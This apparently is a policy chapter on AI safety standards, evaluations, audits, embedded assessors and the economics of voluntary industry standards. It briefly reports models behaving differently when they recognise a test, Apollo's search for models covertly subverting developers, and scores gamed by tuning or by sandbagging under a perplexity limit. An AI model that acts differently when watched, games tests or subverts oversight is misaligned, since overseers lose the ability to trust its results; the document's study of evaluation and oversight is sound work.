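SPEC's first tests lasted a little over two years. Some prominent AI benchmarks have gone from difficult to nearly solved in about half that time.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Earlier leading score | Later leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 39% (November 2023) | 93% (December 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) |
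| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | Under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) |

A benchmark loses its value before scores reach 100%. If two models score 94% and 96% on a 100-question test, the difference could easily be luck, and some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because it had found faulty questions and signs that some of the answers were in models' training data. Answers can get into training data without anyone cheating, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

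Some developers optimize their models for the test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model, tuned for conversation, in a popular ranking based on users' votes, and it came second. The publicly released version later came 32nd.

When safety tests wear out or are gamed, the problem is bigger than an inflated score. Developers report how their models do on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to know whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on these tests. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI in which models behaved differently when they were aware of being evaluated.

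### Should evidence come before verification?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the September 2026 essay in a personal capacity. The essay is about loss of control, the danger that people could no longer stop or correct an AI system that acts against their wishes. That month, several AI companies were discussing having outside evaluators verify their safety promises. Cotra thought this was premature because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove, and no company's claims cover all the important questions.

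AI safety has willing testers but, unlike the helmet standard, no agreed property to test, test procedure or passing threshold. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, proposing explanations for what they see and looking for evidence that could disprove those explanations. Cotra also wants them to publish as much of this evidence as possible so that readers can judge it. Rival companies could then copy methods that work. Outside scientists, who have less to gain from fast development than company employees do, could help decide how much risk is acceptable. Publication would also expose an evaluator who was careless or too friendly to the company. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave out some trade secrets.

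In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should start without delay. They say publication alone isn't enough, because many details of a company's security should stay secret and most readers couldn't interpret them anyway. An auditor could see the confidential material, check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

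Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company more broadly. The researchers recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

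Because AI changes quickly, an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, each report would list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when an important one no longer held. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, at intervals and monitor fast-changing ones automatically. They would choose their own measures and protect them from gaming. The proposal also includes a programme to accredit auditors and ways to encourage demand for audits, including through insurance.

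Brundage and colleagues are more convincing when a claim is already specific. An auditor can check today whether a company ran the tests it described, who can copy a model's weights and whether managers overruled a safety team. Cotra's objection is strongest for a claim such as "this model will not try to escape human control". An auditor with complete access might confirm that the company followed its procedure without knowing whether the procedure detects the danger. Similarly, Orange Book evaluators spent months on documents that did little to show whether a product would resist attack.

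Both sides want outsiders to see more than they do now. Access is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Evaluators also need a question they can answer with that access, and permission to publish enough for others to check the answer.

### Keeping the test data back

In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). This deals with the problem SPEC had with matrix300, a benchmark that compiler writers tuned their software to. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, or tune their software to them.

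When test data is secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes in the questions, so they have to trust NIST more than SPEC's members had to trust SPEC. The data also becomes less secret with use. If a developer can submit many versions of a model and see each score, it can keep the changes that raise the score, and so adapt to the test without reading the questions. NIST can limit this by restricting attempts and replacing the questions, but neither measure stops a test from becoming too easy.

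### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, as its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company also published principles for the evaluators' work, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Under these principles, a safety claim is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers. Such claims would meet part of Cotra's complaint about vagueness.

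On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part.

| Assessor | Task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for signs that models covertly work against their developers |
| METR | Search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error |
| Transluce | Check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
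| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings and help OpenAI's researchers improve training |

The Orange Book's evaluators had to wait for a finished product, whereas these assessors can examine models during training and internal use. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run it is examining, and will see intermediate versions of the model and records of the model's behaviour. This may also help with the problem Volkswagen's cars posed, because records of ordinary work can reveal behaviour that a staged test misses. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of the tests themselves, which FIPS 140 laboratories and Orange Book evaluators were not responsible for questioning.

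The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it hopes to help develop them.

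Apollo's publication terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), are less open than Cotra wants. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing, which a bare certificate would not show.

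Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. One claim Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If Apollo finds two doubtful cases among millions of records, the programme also has no agreed rule for deciding whether the claim has failed or what OpenAI must then do.

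### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that AI companies could share. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity and use it to inform safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. For a text of N pieces, each a word or part of a word, the formula is:

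perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first piece that actually appeared, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second, and so on. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity.

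OpenAI published results for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, avoids the saturation that made other AI benchmarks useless. Scores on a question-and-answer test can't exceed 100%, but a model can keep getting slightly better at predicting text for a long time. Perplexity is also inexpensive to measure repeatedly, and it works on a model before its developer turns it into a product, so it could give an early warning.

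In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports publishing perplexity figures but objects that they cover only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress came from later training that taught models to reason. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. A neutral body could measure models on a common set of text and adjust for how each company divides it, but it would have to keep the text secret, as NIST does with its data.

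Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. It compares 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. About 52% of the pace of improvement would therefore remain even if perplexity stopped improving, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. Companies might also put more effort into later training if they could no longer improve pretraining.

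A limit on perplexity would also reverse the usual incentive to game a test. Computer makers needed clever engineering to make their products look fast, but an AI developer under a limit would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, which is much easier. In Ivanov's example, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing one, because it gives that letter a probability of zero, yet the model could still be extremely capable. A regulator would therefore need to inspect how the developer built the model as well as its score. Even a score that had not been gamed would measure the model's ability, not whether people can control it.

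## What a dominant vendor does to a standard's chances

A supplier is a dominant vendor if its market share or technical lead is large enough for its own choices to shape everyone else's. Such a company can hinder a standard by refusing to follow what others have agreed, create a de facto standard if others copy its design, or enforce a standard by refusing to deal with anyone who doesn't comply. OpenAI, one of the largest AI developers, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, so its competitors have to decide whether to adopt a rival's measure.

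### Why a leader resists compatibility

Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society as a whole. Firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

The earlier example of two firms whose products each cost 3 to make shows why. Suppose buyers would pay 12 more for a product with a network of 14 users. If the firms make their products compatible, each sells seven units at 10 each.

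| Situation | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, and buyers expect equal networks | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Incompatible, and buyers expect the first firm to win | 81 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Compatible | 49 | 49 | 98 |

Two equal firms would both gain from compatibility, but a firm that buyers expect to take the whole market would lose 32, so it has good reason to refuse without a payment. The other firm could offer one, perhaps as a licence fee, and any amount between 32 and 49 would leave both better off.

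Farrell and Klemperer (2006) surveyed the research and concluded that incompatibility is often more profitable than compatibility, especially for a dominant firm with a large installed base, so firms probably choose it too often.

A smaller rival may try to become compatible without the leader's consent. Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, call such a firm a "pesky little brother" and note that when firms want different forms of competition, either side can prevail. The leader can defend itself with patents and copyright, or change its product so often that copies are always out of date. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, describe how Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, and how Nintendo blocked it by claiming intellectual property in an encryption chip inside each game. Rapid progress makes frequent changes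 an easier defence, because the leader has reason to update its product anyway.

These models apply to compatibility standards. A safety standard doesn't usually open the leader's network to competitors, so the leader has less to lose by adopting one. It may still resist because of the cost or because it prefers its own methods.

### IBM's character code and Ford's parts

In 1963, the American Standards Association published ASCII, a code that gives each letter, digit and punctuation mark a number so that different makers' computers can exchange text. IBM had about 70% of the American computer market, and its staff had helped write the standard. The following year, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers with a special mode for ASCII.

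But IBM's card punches and printers used an older IBM code. IBM extended that code into EBCDIC and wrote its software for EBCDIC, so hardly anyone used the ASCII mode. The letter A is 65 in ASCII and 193 in EBCDIC. EBCDIC also has gaps in the alphabet, so a program that finds the next letter by adding 1 goes wrong after the letter I.

In 1968, President Lyndon Johnson ordered that computers the federal government bought from July 1969 must be able to use ASCII. IBM could still keep its own code, EBCDIC, because a machine that could translate between the two complied with the order. IBM's mainframes still use EBCDIC. ASCII spread through newer markets where IBM's installed base mattered less, such as minicomputers and the internet, and IBM chose ASCII for its personal computer in 1981. IBM therefore held back ASCII and made EBCDIC a standard, but only among its own customers.

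The largest American carmakers took little interest in a common standard, even though American carmakers had less to fear from one. The Society of Automobile Engineers (SAE) began standardising car parts in 1910, when the industry used about 800 sizes of lock washer, and cut that number to 16. Smaller carmakers led this work because they bought most of their parts from outside suppliers. Ford and General Motors preferred their own standards.

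Suppose the tools for making a part cost $10,000 a year. A company that builds 1,000 cars a year pays $10 a car. If 50 such companies agree on the same part, each pays 20 cents a car. A company that builds 250,000 cars a year pays 4 cents a car by itself, and would save less than a cent a car by joining the others.

Large AI developers are in a similar position with safety testing. They can spread the cost of their own tests over hundreds of millions of users, so a shared set of tests saves them less than it saves a start-up. When developers use their own tests, outsiders can't easily compare the results.

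### When the companies that build a product write its standard

A dominant company can set a standard quickly. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) point out that it can avoid the deadlocks that slow down committees. It may also pay much of the cost of a big change, because it receives much of the benefit. For example, AT&T long set the rules for connecting equipment to the American telephone network, and Apple controls which applications run on the iPhone. But a dominant company may choose a poor technology, or one that mainly helps it keep competitors out.

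A dominant vendor should in principle want an interface that suits the companies that make add-ons, because good add-ons make its own product more valuable. Farrell and Simcoe list several exceptions, including add-ons that would strengthen a competing platform. US courts found that Microsoft had used illegal tactics to keep users and developers from moving from Windows to the Netscape browser and the Java programming language, both of which worked on many kinds of computer.

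The owner of a standard can give up control of it to reassure companies that are wary of depending on it. Anthropic did this with the Model Context Protocol, as Xerox had earlier when it gave its Ethernet networking technology to a standards body.

A group of companies can also take over a standard from a committee. In the early 2000s, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was responsible for HTML, the language of web pages. It was working on a stricter replacement, XHTML 2, that was not compatible with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but the participants voted against it. Mozilla, Opera and Apple then set up their own group, the WHATWG, to write the extensions.

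The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as the starting point for HTML5 in 2007 and abandoned XHTML 2 in 2009. In 2019, it agreed to leave HTML to the WHATWG, which edits the standard continuously instead of publishing numbered versions.

None of the three companies was dominant in 2004. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had more than 90% of users, and Microsoft did not join the group at first. But a new HTML feature does nothing until browsers support it, so even small browser makers could put one into use, which the W3C couldn't. The three companies also made sure that old pages would keep working.

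Frontier developers have similar power over safety tests, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. If they disliked a committee's tests, they could write their own and run only those. The browser makers wanted a more capable HTML because it would improve their products, but AI developers writing their own safety tests would have a reason to make them easy to pass.

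### When a large company pays for safety alone

When companies face a prisoner's dilemma over a safety standard, none of them adopts it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described when a group can escape this kind of problem. If one member is large enough, its share of the benefit may exceed the whole cost, so it pays for it all and the smaller members benefit for free.

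Suppose a safety standard costs a company $2 billion to adopt and prevents $10 billion of expected losses across the industry, which companies would bear in proportion to their market share. A company with 10% of the market would pay $2 billion to save itself $1 billion, so it won't adopt the standard alone. A company with 40% would save $4 billion, so it will. A company breaks even at a 20% share.

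But a serious AI accident would also harm people outside the industry. The table shows a company's net gain from adopting the standard alone, in billions of dollars, when the industry bears all, half or a tenth of the losses.

| Company's market share | Industry bears all losses | Industry bears half | Industry bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 20% | 0 | −1.0 | −1.8 |
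| 40% | 2.0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| 100% | 8.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

When half the losses fall on outsiders, the required market share doubles to 40%. When the industry bears only a tenth of the losses, even a monopolist would lose money by adopting the standard, although society would gain $8 billion. A large market share can therefore make a company bear more of its industry's losses, but not the losses that fall on outsiders.

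The example also makes the generous assumption that one company can prevent all $10 billion of losses. If a company with 40% of the market can prevent only 40% of them, or $4 billion, its own share of the saving is $1.6 billion, which doesn't cover the cost. When a company can prevent only a share of losses equal to its market share, it needs about 45% of the market to cover the cost, even if no losses fall on outsiders.

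### Rules that cost competitors more

A dominant company may support a strict standard because the standard hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a leader sells 10 million units at $10 each and makes them for $5, for a profit of $50 million. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to the cost of its smaller rivals. If the rivals' costs set the market price, the price rises to $13. Even if the leader then sells only 9 million units, it earns $7 on each, for a profit of $63 million.

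The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1968 that large, mechanised coal mines in America had been able to gain from an industry-wide rise in wages, because it raised costs more at smaller mines, which needed more workers to produce each ton.

Safety standards for AI could also protect the leading developer from competition, because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. A $50 million annual audit would cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue 0.25% of that revenue, but it would cost one with $100 million half. A leader's support for strict rules is therefore weak evidence that the rules are good, though it isn't evidence that they are bad, since a rule can both prevent accidents and protect the leader. Exempting small companies would reduce the harm to competition, but a small company can also release a dangerous model, so an exemption should depend on what the model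 can do.

### How Apple shortened web certificates

A website uses a digital certificate to prove its identity to a visitor's browser. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browser makers decide which issuers to trust. Both groups belong to the CA/Browser Forum, which writes the rules. A new rule needs votes from two-thirds of the issuers and a majority of the browser makers and other software companies.

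In 2019, a certificate could last up to 825 days. Google proposed a limit of 398 days, partly because information in a certificate can become wrong before it expires. For example, someone who sells a website's address may still hold a valid certificate for it. Browsers could check whether an issuer had cancelled a certificate, but these checks were unreliable. The software companies all supported the proposal, but issuers voted it down by 20 to 11, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). A vote in 2017 had also failed, according to Helme's *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*. The issuers had asked their customers, who mostly objected to the extra work of replacing certificates more often, according to DigiCert's *Three, Two, One, Liftoff on One-Year TLS Certificates*.

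Apple then acted alone, announcing in early 2020 that its devices would reject certificates issued from 1 September that lasted more than 398 days. Apple's Clint Wilson confirmed the change to a Mozilla mailing list on 3 March in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020). Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied that an agreement in the forum would have been better, but that "the ball is already rolling". TechBeacon's *Google, Apple, Mozilla enforce 1-year max certificate expiration* reported that Google was preparing to enforce the same limit in Chrome.

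In July 2020, the forum added the limit to its standard, along with several other rules that browser makers already imposed. Seven issuers that had voted against the limit in 2019 voted for the package (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC031*, 2020).

| Vote | Issuers for | Issuers against | Software companies for | Software companies against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019: limit of 398 days | 11 | 20 | 7 | 0 |
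| July 2020: package including the same limit | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| April 2025: limit of 47 days by 2029 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Apple's Safari browser had less than a fifth of web use in 2020, but that was enough to impose a limit on certificate lifetimes because few websites could do without so many visitors. A site normally uses one certificate for all its visitors, so the strictest major browser effectively sets the limit for everyone. Apple could also enforce its rule easily, since a phone can read the dates in a certificate instantly. An issuer could cheat by backdating the certificate, but public logs make many violations easy to find. When GoDaddy issued some certificates that broke the limit, Ryan Sleevi used a public bug report, *GoDaddy*, to ask the company for an explanation.

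By April 2025, resistance had mostly gone. Apple proposed cutting the maximum certificate lifetime to 47 days in stages, and no issuer voted against it, although five abstained, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025). A site will then need about eight certificates a year, so most owners will have to automate renewal.

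Apple bypassed a committee where the companies that would have to deal with unhappy customers could block the change. Ordinary web users, who benefited from the change, had no vote. But the same power would have let Apple impose a bad rule, and Apple bore little of the burden of this change.

A company that controls something AI developers need could try the same method. For example, a cloud provider could refuse to host a model without a valid safety certificate, though it couldn't easily tell whether the tests behind the certificate were any good.

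### Who is dominant in AI

Different companies lead in different parts of the AI industry. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on large language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. In 2023, OpenAI had received 50% and Anthropic 12%. OpenAI was much stronger among consumers, with more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by October 2025.

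Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. The three shares in Menlo's estimate alone give about 2,800, and a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated under US merger guidelines. All three companies would also exceed the 20% threshold in the safety standard example. But if half the losses fell on outsiders, none of them would gain by adopting the standard alone.

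The technical lead changes faster than market shares do. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published a new version of its index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. By 17 November, Anthropic was back in first place with Claude Fable 5.2, so the lead had changed hands at least twice in three weeks. Google had last held first place in April, in a tie with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

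Ranking first on this index is weak evidence of market power. Google at first offered Carbon only to selected users, so most customers couldn't use it while it ranked first. The ranking also depends on the choice of tests. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's previous model and GPT-6 Astra 53 points each. Four weeks later, Astra led the same Google model by 57 to 50 in the new version of the index. No model came first in all nine tests.

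Nvidia is closer to a traditional dominant vendor. Analysts have usually put its share of AI chip sales at 80% or more, and its CUDA software is a de facto standard. But its largest customers are looking for alternatives. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips.

Nvidia could in principle enforce a safety standard by refusing to supply developers that ignored it. It has little commercial reason to, because it makes money by selling more chips. It has also resisted some proposed controls. In August 2025, when American politicians were considering ways to track or disable exported chips, Nvidia's chief security officer publicly opposed building "kill switches" into them.

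### Does a changing lead help?

A company that may soon lose its lead has more reason to accept a common standard. In the example of the two firms, the leader makes 81 if it stays ahead with an incompatible product and nothing if its rival takes over. Compatibility guarantees it 49. It should prefer compatibility if it thinks its chance of staying ahead is below about 60%. A developer that has just lost first place twice in a year may well think its chance is lower than that.

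Competition also lets a business that wants better evidence of safety buy from another developer if one refuses to provide it. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's misleading test results, as they did at SPEC. No single developer can stop a standard from spreading if the others want it.

The prisoner's dilemma over time-consuming precautions gets worse when the lead changes hands often. Google released Carbon four weeks after Argon, and at that pace a developer that took 60 days for extra tests could miss two rounds of releases. If every developer had to take the same 60 days, their ranking might hardly change.

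Developers may also wait for one another to pay. In the safety standard example, if the industry bore all the losses, companies with shares of 40%, 27% and 21% would each gain by adopting the standard alone, but each would save another $2 billion if someone else adopted it instead. A company with nearly the whole market would know that nobody else was going to pay.

There is some evidence that competition has shortened testing. OpenAI had a clear lead when it prepared GPT-4, which it finished training in August 2022 and released the following March. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, whereas GPT-4's testers had months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. But better tools could explain part of the change, and GPT-4 was a larger and less predictable advance than many later releases, so the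 comparison doesn't show how much of the change competition caused.

When the lead keeps changing, developers are therefore more likely to adopt shared formats and test methods, which take few resources and help whoever is behind. They are less likely to take precautions that delay a release, unless someone outside the competition can make them all do so together.

### If one developer pulled far ahead

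A developer with a 12-month lead could spend three months on extra tests and still be nine months ahead. It would also bear a larger share of any damage to the industry. Its methods could become a de facto standard without a committee. It could also require its business customers to follow safety rules, as Apple did with certificate issuers.

The vendor's managers would largely decide whether it did any of this, because competitors would put little pressure on them. They might instead use the lead to develop the next model sooner, or keep their best models in-house and outside a standard's scope. In the earlier example, a monopolist still lost $1 billion by adopting the standard when outsiders bore nine-tenths of the losses, so a vendor's size alone would not make it guard against the worst accidents.

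Outsiders would also find the leader harder to check. Evaluators now learn what to look for by comparing several developers' models and methods, and they would have nothing comparable to the leader's. A mandated standard might be simpler to apply with only one company to regulate at the frontier. But the government might also depend on that company for its own AI systems and for the expertise to judge whether they were safe.

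## Voluntary standards among competing developers

When several developers compete at the frontier, each can gain by skipping a costly precaution that the others take. They may all take it anyway if they expect to keep dealing with one another, because a company that skips it can later lose its rivals' cooperation.

### When rivals keep an agreement

In the earlier example, two developers each earned 8 if both followed a safety standard and 5 if neither did. A developer that skipped the standard while its rival followed it earned 10. Now suppose they face the same choice in every release cycle. Each follows the standard until the other skips it, and after that neither follows it again.

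A developer that cheats earns 10 instead of 8 in the first round, a gain of 2. In every later round it earns 5 instead of 8, a loss of 3. Whether cheating pays depends on the developer's discount factor, δ, which is the value it puts on a payoff in the next round as a share of the same payoff now. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 today. The later losses add up to 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ and so on, which equals 3δ/(1 − δ). This total is at least 2 when δ is 0.4 or more, so the agreement can then hold. The general condition is:

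δ ≥ (payoff from cheating − payoff from cooperating) ÷ (payoff from cheating − payoff after breakdown)

Most companies would easily meet a threshold of 0.4. But if fast growth in capabilities raises the payoff from cheating to 20, the threshold rises to 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8.

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the game continues. A developer that thinks there is a 30% chance of no next round has a δ of at most 0.7, even if it is perfectly patient. It would keep the agreement when cheating yields 10 and break it when cheating yields 20. In most industries the game has no obvious end, but some people in AI expect the first developer with self-improving systems to leave the others behind for good. A developer that believes it is in the last round would not expect to lose any future cooperation by cheating.

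The calculation also assumes that the other developer notices the cheating after one round. If it takes longer, the cheater collects the higher payoff for longer, and the threshold rises.

| Payoff from cheating | Rival notices after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Rapid progress can help deter cheating, because if developers release models every month instead of every year, punishment can come sooner and so count for more in a developer's decision. But a four-month investigation then spans four release cycles instead of a third of one.

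A high enough δ makes the agreement possible but not certain. If each developer expects the other to cheat, both will. The agreement can also end if one developer wrongly suspects the other of cheating and retaliates. An inspector whom both trust helps prevent such mistakes and catch real cheating.

### A chemical industry programme without penalties

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere feared that the public would blame them all. The Canadian industry started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main US trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Members worked to implement six codes on subjects such as process safety and pollution prevention, and reported their own progress. In the 1990s the association did not require outside audits or expel companies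 that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced pollution. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report the hazardous chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Emissions were falling across the industry, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

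King and Lenox suggest that without penalties, some companies joined to improve their reputation and did little of the work. Another possible explanation is that companies with worse pollution, which were more likely to join, may have faced harder problems. Factories also report their own pollution, so a member that began measuring more carefully could appear to pollute more.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed the first of these in 2013 with a statistical method designed to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of which companies chose to join. They still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members. But in a companion study they estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds.

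These findings are consistent with each other if companies worked hardest to prevent the harms that would hurt them most. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. An AI agreement without penalties might similarly do more to prevent accidents that embarrass developers than to prevent harm that nobody can trace to them. The US chemical association later decided that self-reporting was not enough, and in the 2000s began requiring members to obtain independent certification.

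### Nuclear operators with inspectors

American nuclear operators set up a much stricter programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about them *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all.

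INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Many of the inspectors work for other operators, so they know what a well-run plant looks like. The team spends about two weeks there and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it has shown the grades to the operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

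This pressure sometimes worked only with government help. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's president and chairman both left in early 1988. The threat of an NRC shutdown gave other boards a good reason to listen to INPO.

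| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company itself | Visiting inspectors |
| Who could compare members | Mainly the association | The other chief executives |
| Cost of doing badly | Little | Embarrassment, higher insurance premiums, attention from the NRC |
| Companies outside | Many | None |
| Competition between members | Often direct | Little in the early years, because most had regional monopolies |

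Reactors ran much more reliably after INPO was founded. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. American reactors' output rose from less than 60% of their maximum in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s.

Researchers find it hard to tell how much of this INPO caused, because every operator joined and they cannot compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did. The many new rules the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island, operators' growing experience, and the higher earnings from keeping reactors running may also have contributed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that electricity deregulation and the consolidation of ownership were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance, so those changes probably explain part of the later gains. INPO's inspections could also miss serious faults.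 In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity almost through the reactor's steel lid, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' fear that one accident could hurt them all, but they compete for the same customers and engineers. A Google employee who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI could learn a lot about a competitor's work. Reactors also changed slowly, so an inspector's experience stayed useful for decades.

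### What AI developers promised

In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including outside testing of new models and protection of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model. Nine more companies joined over the next year. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

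Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had made public. A company with excellent security might have scored zero because it disclosed nothing about its practices, so the low scores reflect a lack of public evidence more than a lack of security. Rivals have the same problem when they try to tell whether a competitor is cheating.

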